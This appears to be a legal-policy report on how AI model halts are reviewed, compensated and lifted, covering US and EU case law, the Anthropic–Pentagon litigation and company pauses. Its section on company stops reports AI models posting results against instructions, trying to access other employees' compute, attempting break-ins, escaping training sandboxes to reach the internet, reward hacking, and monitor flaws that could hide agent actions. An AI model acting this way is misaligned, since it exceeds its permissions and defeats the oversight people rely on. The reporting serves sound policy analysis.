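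Two food cases show how the test might apply to a halted model. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld compensation for turkey breeders who had to sell a healthy flock for slaughter because a quarantine prevented them from selling its eggs. In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), the same court refused to compensate an egg producer for restrictions that followed salmonella outbreaks linked to its farms. A developer whose model turned out to be safe would want to compare itself to the turkey breeders. But it would usually have other products, and it could sell the model again after the halt, so its loss might look too small or too temporary to require compensation.

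A takings claim also assumes that the government had authority to act. A developer arguing that export controls do not cover a chatbot would be making a different complaint, which can get an order cancelled but usually does not lead to payment. Customers have an even weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Company v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, which made a customer's valuable purchase contract worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. A company in Legion LegalTech's position would face the same problem.

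The second route is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence. It excludes claims based on discretionary policy decisions and claims for interference with contracts. In March 1989 the Food and Drug Administration kept Chilean fruit off the US market after finding traces of cyanide in two grapes. Growers and importers argued that the laboratory had been careless. In *Fisher Brothers Sales v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected their claims because blocking the fruit was a discretionary policy decision, even if it rested on a negligent test. A developer would probably lose for the same reason if officials had relied on a badly run test of its model.

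A better rule exists for halts that a court orders at a private party's request. Federal Rule 65(c) requires a party seeking a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction to provide security to cover the other side's losses if the restraint proves wrongful. If a rival posts $10 million and persuades a judge to halt a model, and the halt proves wrongful and costs the developer $30 million, the developer can normally recover up to $10 million. But the federal government does not have to provide security, and the rule does not apply when an agency issues its own order without going to court.

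In the Italian fine case, by contrast, the company had to provide the security. The court suspended the €15 million fine only after OpenAI had provided a guarantee for the full amount. When OpenAI won a year later, the court released the guarantee but left each side to pay its own legal costs, partly because the legal question was new. A company can therefore lose money even if its challenge succeeds, and a small developer might be unable to obtain such a guarantee.

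EU law is more open to claims in principle. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage caused by its institutions, which would include damage from a mistaken Commission measure against a general-purpose model. The claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. If the institution had wide discretion, the breach is sufficiently serious only if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion.

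The Court of Justice set out this test in *Bergaderm* (2000). The Commission had restricted an ingredient in a sun lotion because of a suspected cancer risk, and the lotion's maker, which went into liquidation, lost its claim. *Artegodan* (2012) is even less encouraging for developers. A drug company had persuaded the EU's courts to annul the withdrawal of its slimming medicine, partly because the Commission had lacked the power to order it. The company still received no damages, because the breach was not serious enough.

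Article 340 does not cover national authorities, which handle most measures under the AI Act. Claims against them go to national courts, where EU law requires compensation on similar conditions and national law may be more generous.

Customers may instead get a refund from the developer. After the 2023 order, OpenAI refunded Italian users who had bought a ChatGPT subscription that March. But a business that depends on a model may lose far more than the subscription fee that a refund covers.

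### Compensation and the fear of deterring necessary action

The main argument against compensation is that an authority facing a large bill would hesitate to stop a dangerous system. The earlier threshold for keeping an order in place helps to show when this fear is justified. With a harm (*H*) of $1 billion and a cost of halting a safe model (*C*) of $100 million, a halt was worthwhile if the chance of danger (*p*) exceeded about 9 percent. Two more quantities describe the authority's incentives:

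- *b*: the share of the harm that the authority takes into account, for example because it expects blame;
- *k*: the share of the cost of a mistaken halt that it has to pay.

An authority that considers only its own costs will order a halt if:

*p* × *b* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *k* × *C*

When *k* equals *b*, the authority acts at the threshold that is best for society as a whole. With the same figures, suppose it takes only a tenth of the harm into account:

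| Share of the cost that the authority pays | Chance of danger above which it acts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent |
| All of it | 50 percent |

The authority would halt a model on the slightest suspicion if no compensation were due, but if full compensation were due, it would leave a model online despite a 40 percent chance that it was dangerous. Partial compensation gives the best result in this example, but nobody can measure *b* precisely. Officials who expect to be blamed for a disaster may take most of the harm into account, in which case a higher payment would be appropriate.

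Officials rarely pay compensation from their own budgets. In the United States, a permanent Treasury fund covers most court awards against the federal government. This weakens officials' incentive to be careful, although a large award can still embarrass an agency.

The US government compensates owners when it destroys poultry to contain bird flu, and it has still culled large flocks, which suggests that compensation need not prevent urgent action. The payments also encourage farmers to report outbreaks early. A developer that expected some compensation might similarly be quicker to report a suspected fault. But a developer usually has far more control over its product than a farmer has over a virus, so compensating developers for dangerous models would reward carelessness.

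A reasonable compromise would be for the authority to pay nothing for the first few days if it had reasonable grounds to act, but to compensate the developer for delay after that. Suppose the authority halts a safe model and tests clear it on day 20, but the order stays in force until day 60. If the halt costs the developer $100 million a month, the 40 unnecessary days cost about $133 million. Making the authority pay part of that sum would give it a reason to lift the order promptly without discouraging it from acting on the first day. A developer that hid evidence or delayed the tests should receive less.

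The law would also have to decide how much of the money goes to customers. Individual claims would be slow and expensive to assess, so it would be more practical to make fixed payments to business customers that can show they depended on the service. Customers should receive these payments even if the developer's misconduct reduces its award, since they had no part in the misconduct.

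## Comparison with ordinary administrative and judicial review

A developer that wants its system back, not just compensation, can ordinarily ask the agency to reconsider the order or ask a court to set it aside. The developer has to start either process, and the order usually stays in force until there is a decision. That can take a long time, as it did in Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon.

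### Reconsideration, lawsuit and interim relief

Federal law has no general procedure for asking an agency to reconsider an order against one company, so any right to ask comes from a particular statute or the agency's own rules. Under the Commerce Department's export regulations, a company directly harmed by a BIS action has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The action stays in effect unless the Under Secretary suspends it, and the regulations require only that he decide within a reasonable time. This procedure probably covered the June letter to Anthropic, but the appeal would have gone to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the order before Congress in July.

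A company can often challenge an agency's action in court without first appealing within the agency. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a person suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) must first appeal within the agency only if a statute requires it, or if an agency rule requires it and also suspends the action while the appeal is pending.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a person harmed by a final agency action ask a federal court to set it aside. The judge can do so if the agency exceeded its powers, violated the Constitution, skipped a required procedure, or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. An action is arbitrary and capricious if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that its evidence contradicts. The judge normally considers only the record the agency had when it acted, and disregards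 errors that made no difference.

A successful challenge does not always lift the order. Under the D.C. Circuit's *Allied-Signal* test (1993), judges may send a faulty decision back to the agency but leave it in force, depending on how serious the fault is and how much disruption lifting it would cause. An agency that explained its order badly but had good evidence of danger would have a strong case for keeping the order in force.

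A final judgment can take many months, so interim relief matters most to a developer whose model is offline. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won an injunction that restricted the Navy's use of sonar near whales off California. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged. It held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that:

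- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships is in its favour;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

The justices thought the lower courts had been too lenient in accepting a mere possibility of irreparable harm. They also deferred to senior naval officers who said the restrictions would damage training. A developer can usually show that it is losing money it will never recover. The last two factors are much harder for it to satisfy, because officials will argue that other people may get hurt if the judge is wrong.

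### The exemption for export controls

In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress exempted export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA's) rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), *Administrative procedure*). A court therefore cannot use the APA to set aside an arbitrary export order or to postpone one during a lawsuit. The exemption has two exceptions, both for penalty proceedings, including those under the rules against foreign boycotts.

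The previous export statute contained a similar exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, described licensing decisions under that statute as final and unreviewable. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) adds that in 1988 Congress gave limited access to the courts to exporters that the department had successfully penalised. A developer relying on similar access would have to violate an order before it could challenge the order in court.

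Constitutional claims probably survive the exemption, because courts do not read a statute as barring them unless Congress has made that very clear. A developer can probably also claim that the department exceeded its statutory powers (an *ultra vires* claim). The D.C. Circuit upheld such a claim under the previous statute in *Dart v. United States* (1988). An administrative judge had cleared a businessman of export violations, and a Commerce official reversed the decision and penalised him. The court ruled against the department because the statute let the official affirm, modify or vacate such a decision, but not reverse it.

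These claims seldom succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a yarn maker in Xinjiang argued that the department had no power to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused an injunction because the company could not show that the department had violated a clear and specific command in the statute.

The exemption would have badly weakened Anthropic's best arguments against the June order. Under the APA, Anthropic could have complained that the letter gave no factual basis and that cheaper models found the same vulnerabilities. Without the APA, a judge could consider the missing reasons as part of a due-process claim but would have much less room to question the evidence. Anthropic could still have argued that a chatbot's answers are not exports, but lawyers disagreed about this, which suggests the statute does not clearly forbid such an order.

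A successful lawsuit by Legion LegalTech might also have won access to Fable 5 only for that company, and not for Anthropic's other customers. Judges commonly use the APA to set an order aside for everyone, but in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should generally go no further than necessary to give the plaintiff complete relief.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

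The Pentagon's action against Anthropic was a procurement measure, not a shutdown. The Pentagon stopped buying Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and told its contractors not to use Claude in their Pentagon work. Claude stayed online for everyone else, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems.

The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors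 from doing any business with it, even outside their military work.

Hegseth then issued formal designations under two procurement laws, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file two cases. On 9 March it sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, and in Washington over the section 4713 designation.

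#### Opposite results on interim relief

On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction halting Trump's ban on the company's AI. Tillman (2026), in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*, reports that Lin thought the ban looked "designed to punish" Anthropic. Lin delayed her order for a week to give time for an appeal by the government, which filed notice of appeal on 2 April.

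In Washington, Anthropic asked for a stay on 11 March, and the D.C. Circuit refused it on 8 April. The court's *Order* (2026) applied the stay test from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which is very similar to the one in *Winter*. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government even if it won. They did not say which side was likely to win. They refused the stay because they thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than leaving the military free to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict.

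A stay in the Pentagon case would have forced the military to keep using a supplier it no longer wanted, whereas a stay of a shutdown would only let a developer serve willing customers. A shutdown would also cause larger losses, and they would fall on many companies. But the government would argue that the model endangered the public, and judges might defer to that claim just as readily.

The government had argued that the law did not allow the judges to grant a stay, and the judges did not rule on that question. A statute on AI shutdowns should specify whether courts can grant one, because a company shouldn't have to spend weeks arguing about it while its model is offline.

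After the two rulings, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under section 4713, although Lin had blocked the wider bans. When an agency bases a measure on two statutes, a company may have to challenge it successfully under both to have it lifted.

#### The Pentagon reviews its own decision

Section 4713 has its own review procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. Normally, before excluding a company, an agency must notify it, give it 30 days to respond and find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If national security is urgently at stake, the agency can act first, but it must then send the notice, promptly consider the company's response and make any appropriate changes "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent problem. It must also review each determination once a year.

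These duties apply even if the company does not sue, so this is a form of automatic review. Its weakness is that the official who made the decision also reviews it and has no fixed deadline for the first review. Anthropic received the result by 4 June, 93 days after the determination of 3 March, and the exclusion remained in place.

The Pentagon seems to have changed its reasons without changing the result. Lin later found that the Pentagon's original risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after installation, and that the government had since backed away from this claim. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the June decision implausibly presented the designation as not depending on any particular view of that access. An outside reviewer would have been much more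 likely to ask whether the exclusion still made sense without its main factual basis.

#### Opposite final rulings

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a required prior hearing and misapplied section 3252. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three challenged actions. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access, so the Pentagon's remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. Lin also noted that, days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude.

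The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The difference between the statutes explains part of the conflict. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the word covered only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage mentioned beside it.

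The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin found no urgency that excused the government from hearing Anthropic first, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing afterward because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. Lin also held that the Pentagon's procedural errors had mattered. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects that the D.C. Circuit excused the missing steps because they "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If other courts follow that reasoning, a right to be heard will give the least protection against officials who have already made up their minds.

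On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the determination of 3 March | Days after Anthropic sued |
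|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Injunction in San Francisco | 23 | 17 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit refuses a stay | 36 | 30 |
| 19 May | D.C. Circuit hears oral argument | 77 | 71 |
| 4 June, at the latest | Pentagon finishes its own review | 93 | 87 |
| 27 August | Final ruling in San Francisco | 177 | 171 |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion | 206 | 200 |
| 20 November | Petition for a rehearing still pending | 262 | 256 |

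This was quick for federal litigation, and the D.C. Circuit had agreed to hurry, but it would have been too slow for the suspension of Fable 5. If Anthropic had sued on 12 June and a judge had moved as fast as Lin, the injunction would have come on 29 June, one day before the government withdrew the controls. If the judge had also delayed the injunction by a week, as Lin did, it would not have taken effect until 6 July. At the two courts' pace, the final rulings would have come on 30 November and 29 December.

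### When the agency issues the order again

A win in court may also be short-lived. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), companies that served deepwater rigs challenged the drilling moratorium that the Interior Department imposed after the Deepwater Horizon spill. They sued on 7 June, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium 15 days later. The department had assumed without explanation that other rigs were as dangerous as the failed one. It had also suggested that outside experts supported its recommendations, but several of them publicly rejected a blanket six-month halt.

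The department issued its second moratorium on 12 July, 20 days after the injunction. The new version applied to rigs based on their equipment instead of water depth and came with a longer explanation, but it stopped mostly the same drilling. The department lifted it in October.

Under the APA, if a judge rejects an order because the agency explained it badly, the agency may generally reach the same result again for better reasons. That is sensible when the danger is real. But by July the department had had almost three months since the explosion to hear from the companies, so it had much less excuse for acting before it did so.

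An AI statute could therefore let an authority replace a blocked order but require a hearing before the new order takes effect, unless the authority relies on facts that emerged after the court's ruling. The judge could delay the ruling's effect for a few days, as Lin did with her injunction, to prevent a dangerous system from returning in the meantime.

### Interim relief in the EU courts

A developer challenging a European Commission order against its general-purpose model would go to the EU's General Court. Filing a case does not suspend the order, but the court can suspend it under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union if the circumstances require. Article 279 allows the court to order any other interim measures it finds necessary.

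The developer must show that it has a serious argument that the order is unlawful, that it urgently needs to avoid serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours it. The court's president normally decides. In a very urgent case, the president can suspend the order provisionally before the Commission has replied.

EU judges are stricter than US judges about financial harm. They usually treat lost revenue as reparable because the company can seek damages later, unless the loss threatens its survival or would permanently damage its market position. A large company with other products might therefore fail to show urgency even if its best model was offline. The rule is hard on developers because the EU courts rarely award damages for mistaken safety measures.

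The balance of interests can be just as difficult. In 1999 Pfizer asked the court to suspend an EU ban on using one of its antibiotics in animal feed. Scientists disagreed about the risk to people, but the court's president refused because public health took precedence over the company's economic interests.

In September 2023, the president of the EU's General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site, less than three months after the company applied for the suspension. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024, giving priority to the EU's interest in applying its new rules for online platforms without delay.

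Developers must go to national courts to challenge measures by national authorities. EU law requires these courts to be able to grant interim relief, but leaves much of the procedure to each country.

### Comparing the routes

The table compares these ordinary routes with two examples of automatic review, the hearing for suspended food plants in the United States and the Italian data protection board's vote on its president's urgent orders.

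| | Agency reconsideration | US court | EU court | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Usually the company | A person or company the order harms | A party that has already filed a case against the measure | The order or a date set by law |
| Time to a first decision | 5 days under the AI Kill Switch bill; no fixed limit for BIS appeals | 17 and 30 days after Anthropic sued | Under 3 months for Amazon; faster if very urgent | Food hearing within 2 business days; Italian vote within 30 days |
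| Does the order stand meanwhile? | Usually | Yes, unless a judge suspends it | Yes, unless a judge suspends it | Usually, but the Italian order lapses without a vote |
| Who may take part | Usually only the company | The parties; others may submit briefs if the court allows it | The parties, and others with a direct interest | The company, and users if the law includes them |
| Expertise | Strong on the subject | Strong on law, limited on AI | Strong on law, limited on AI | Depends on the reviewer |
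| Remedy | Change or withdraw the order | Suspend it, set it aside or send it back | Suspend it, then annul it | Confirm, change or end the order |
| Power over the return to service | Can set and approve technical conditions | Can remove the legal barrier but rarely supervises a repair | Can remove the legal barrier but rarely supervises a repair | Can approve a repair if the law says so |

The strongest argument for courts is their independence. Lin did not work for Hegseth and could reject his explanation without risking her job. The lawsuit also made the government's reasons public. The Pentagon had to produce its records, which showed that it had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced one.

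Court rulings also set precedents, although these can go against developers. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, the government can argue that ordinary restrictions built into software make its supplier a security risk. National Law Review notes that the same reasoning might apply to a supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. A private settlement would have left that question open.

Courts can also hear from people who aren't parties to a case. The docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. At least one brief supported the government. But people who submit such briefs can't appeal the ruling or call witnesses, and a lone customer is unlikely to have a law firm ready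 to write one within days.

Automatic review is faster because it starts on a fixed date, without waiting for someone to prepare a lawsuit. It can also send technical questions to people who understand them. In April, the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic could change its models after delivery. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A few engineers with access to the Pentagon's systems could probably have found out within days what Anthropic could change.

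A company also does not have to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs. It is unclear how much suing would hurt a developer. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which could easily discourage other companies. But she noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos during the lawsuit. A small developer that the government needs less would have more reason to worry.

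The Pentagon's own review started automatically, but it took three months and left the decision with the official who had originally made it. An automatic start is therefore not enough, and a company that has to choose between such a review and a judge should usually prefer the judge.

### Using both

Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but, as Perez quotes it, only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could provide this by combining automatic review before a separate board with access to the courts:

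1. The developer may go to court on the first day to argue that the authority has no legal power to issue the order.
2. The board automatically holds a hearing on the facts and publishes a reasoned decision, keeping any secret evidence in a sealed record for the judges.
3. Either side may challenge that decision in court. The statute expressly allows a stay and sets a deadline for ruling on one.

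The published decision would give the judges a proper record to examine, which they often lack in an emergency. They could rely on the board's technical findings if the evidence supported them, but would decide for themselves what the statute means, as the Supreme Court already requires in ordinary APA cases under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The main drawback is that a developer could lose before the board and then repeat its arguments in court, so judges should hear new technical evidence only if the developer could not have presented it earlier.

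This procedure might not have restored Fable 5 much sooner in June 2026. If the board had held its hearing by 16 June, as under the food statute, and taken ten days to decide, it would have ruled on 26 June, four days before the government withdrew the controls. But Anthropic would have had an independent finding on the jailbreak.

Congress would have to change section 4821 before judges could review an export-control order in this way. It could leave ordinary export licensing exempt and allow full review only when an order makes a product unavailable inside the United States. The test should be the order's practical effect, because the June letter formally barred only foreign nationals.

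## Stops and restarts decided by companies

An independent board could review orders from public authorities, but companies halt AI systems more often than agencies or courts do. Companies usually decide for themselves when to restart the systems, and none of the forty AI instruments that Perez surveyed specifies who else should take part in that decision.

### How often anything stops a harmful system

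Perez worked from a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether somebody could have stopped it. Removing the 187 incidents in which AI was not judged central left 1,213.

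Perez resolved the models' disagreements with a fixed set of rules and judged the hardest cases himself. He settled on the rules after seeing how the models disagreed on 200 incidents, but before resolving the full set.

Nothing stopped the AI system in 972 incidents, about 80 percent of the total. Companies, platforms and cloud hosts made 110 of the 241 stops (46 percent), and agencies and courts made 99 (41 percent). The other 32 were technical cut-offs.

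The two models agreed 80 percent of the time on what had stopped a system, but two coders who mostly answer "nothing" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez points out, though, that kappa tends to look low when one answer dominates. The models agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. They could also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the answer in five.

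The count of company stops is less certain because one coding rule excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete. Perez's data record no stop for a shopping mall that docked its security robots within days after one hit a small child, but they do record one for Uber, which suspended its driverless tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases are hard to distinguish clearly, and a looser rule would probably add company stops.

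The database also misses most cases in which a company prevents harm by halting a model before anyone outside notices, so the public knows about these cases mainly from what companies choose to publish.

### OpenAI's three pauses

OpenAI has published the most about its own restarts. The first involved an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions, including posting its results publicly against instructions. OpenAI cut off access and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session. The user then decides whether the model may continue, so the person who wants the task finished also judges whether the pause was a mistake.

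OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. Based on these results, the company decided to restore limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

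OpenAI gave no figures for the replay and mentioned no outside check. It acknowledged that the model might not repeat its original behaviour in a replay, which makes a good result harder to interpret. Its severity ratings are also debatable. In one "low-severity" case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, which an outside reviewer might have taken more seriously.

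The second pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working on tasks in its research clusters that let them run code or use tools with internet access, then decided task by task which could resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour.

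OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements but does not report the results of the smaller runs. It does report tests of Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release. In one test, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56 percent of the time. But the large run was meant for future versions of Astra, and a good result for one version is only weak evidence of how a later one will behave during training.

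After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help establish what the agents had done, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess their behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). The groups' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, two days before the large run resumed. However, the investigation concerned the agents' past behaviour, and OpenAI did not present it as approval of the new run. A reader's comment on the report quotes METR as saying that the investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, and that the company invited them back twice because the first data were too limited.

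Under OpenAI's August rules, if monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. The company sets security requirements for restarting work but does not specify who must approve a restart or how certain that person must be.

The third pause began in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

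OpenAI again supplied the evidence itself. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes how the company built offline environments for training and had its strongest models try to escape. The models found new flaws and reached the internet, and the company made repairs before resuming. It reported no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to find, or easy ones that the monitors would notice, so the claim depends heavily on how good the monitors are.

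On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several flaws, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. The repairs may well have been in place by 1 October, but the only public evidence is OpenAI's own statement.

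### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and some of its training environments in July and August 2026. On 31 August it also disclosed two earlier delays. In February, as Perez notes, it had rolled back part of Mythos Preview's training after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the intended task. In April it had frozen some of its reinforcement learning environments.

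Anthropic did not disclose either of the earlier delays at the time, so the public could not question its evidence or its decision to continue. In the same document, the company called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating the pace of AI development. Verification would also matter for pauses, since a company that stops on its own initiative cannot know whether its rivals have quietly stopped too.

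### When a provider cuts off a customer

Companies also stop AI products that belong to others. Suppose a travel firm sells a booking agent that uses another company's model, runs on a cloud host and reaches customers through an app store. Any of these three suppliers can take the agent out of service, and the travel websites it visits can also block it.

The travel firm's rights depend mainly on its contracts. These commonly let a supplier suspend a customer immediately for a security risk, unlawful use or a breach of its usage policy. Some promise notice and time to correct the problem in less urgent cases. Customers usually appeal by sending a form or message to the supplier's support or safety staff, and the service normally stays off while they consider it. Large customers may be able to negotiate a deadline, a named contact or a second review by senior managers, but small ones generally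 have to accept the standard terms, which often also limit how much money they can recover.

Legislation can leave less time for a hearing before a company revokes access. California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the label marking AI-made content. A customer that disputes the accusation therefore has at most four days to persuade the developer.

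Lawsuits over blocked access can last for years. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that used automated software to collect data from LinkedIn's public profiles. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court upheld it twice. But in November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, a judge upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on automated collection, and hiQ then agreed to a permanent injunction against itself. The preliminary injunction still helped hiQ by keeping the data available while the case continued. An appeal to a supplier's support staff rarely preserves access in this way. Perez expects disputes about blocked AI agents to start from cases like this.

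The EU's Digital Services Act gives some customers a cheaper way to appeal. Article 20 applies to online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, if a platform removes their material or suspends their account on the grounds that the material is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The platform must give reasons for its decision on the complaint and cannot leave that decision entirely to automated tools.

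Article 21 then lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and charges the user little or nothing. Its decision does not bind the platform, and neither article requires the platform to restore the product in the meantime.

| Who cuts off the AI product | Must it give reasons under Article 17? | Do Articles 20 and 21 apply? |
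|---|---|---|
| App store | Yes | Yes, unless the store is a small company |
| Public site that hosts users' models or chatbots | Yes | Probably, with the same exception |
| Cloud host | Yes | Usually not, because it stores material without spreading it to the public |
| Company that supplies a model through a software connection | Uncertain | Usually not, for the same reason |
| Website that blocks a visiting agent | Usually not | Usually not, unless the site is a platform and objects to what the agent posted |

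All three articles also apply only to decisions about illegal material or material that breaks the supplier's terms. They do not cover a supplier's decision to withdraw its own model because it is dangerous, so Anthropic's European customers could not have used them to get Fable 5 back in June. The travel firm could use them if an app store removed its agent for breaking the store's content rules, but probably not if the model's developer ended its access for the same conduct.

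### Would outside review discourage companies from stopping?

The case for outside review of restarts is that the company gains from resuming while others bear part of the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. A company may also miss weaknesses in its own defences, as the METR and Redwood review showed.

In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research assessed a company's written analysis of a training mistake and mostly agreed with it. Redwood argued that AI companies should have outsiders check whether their evidence supports their claims about risk, though it has an interest in the idea because it offers to do such reviews. The exercise suggests that a reviewer can sometimes test a company's reasoning without spending weeks inside the company.

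The main objection to requiring an outsider's permission after each pause is that these pauses are voluntary, and the requirement could discourage them. Stopping is already expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the tighter security, and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing for the investigation of the July hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If a pause also meant waiting for permission, a manager with an ambiguous warning might let the system run, or halt it quietly and call it maintenance.

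Companies and other institutions already often don't stop a system when they could. In 340 of the incidents Perez studied, somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did, compared with 241 in which something stopped it. A rule that made stopping less attractive could therefore do considerable damage, although nobody seems to have measured how strongly AI companies would react to one.

Reviewing restarts can do more harm than good if it deters companies from stopping systems voluntarily. Suppose 100 AI systems have a dangerous fault and companies voluntarily stop 50 of them, then restart ten without fixing the fault. That leaves 60 dangerous systems running. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of bad restarts would reduce that to 52. Review would still help slightly if it deterred eight of the 50 stops, but it would do harm if it deterred nine. If companies wrongly restarted only 5 percent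 of the systems they stopped, instead of 20 percent, deterring three stops would make review harmful.

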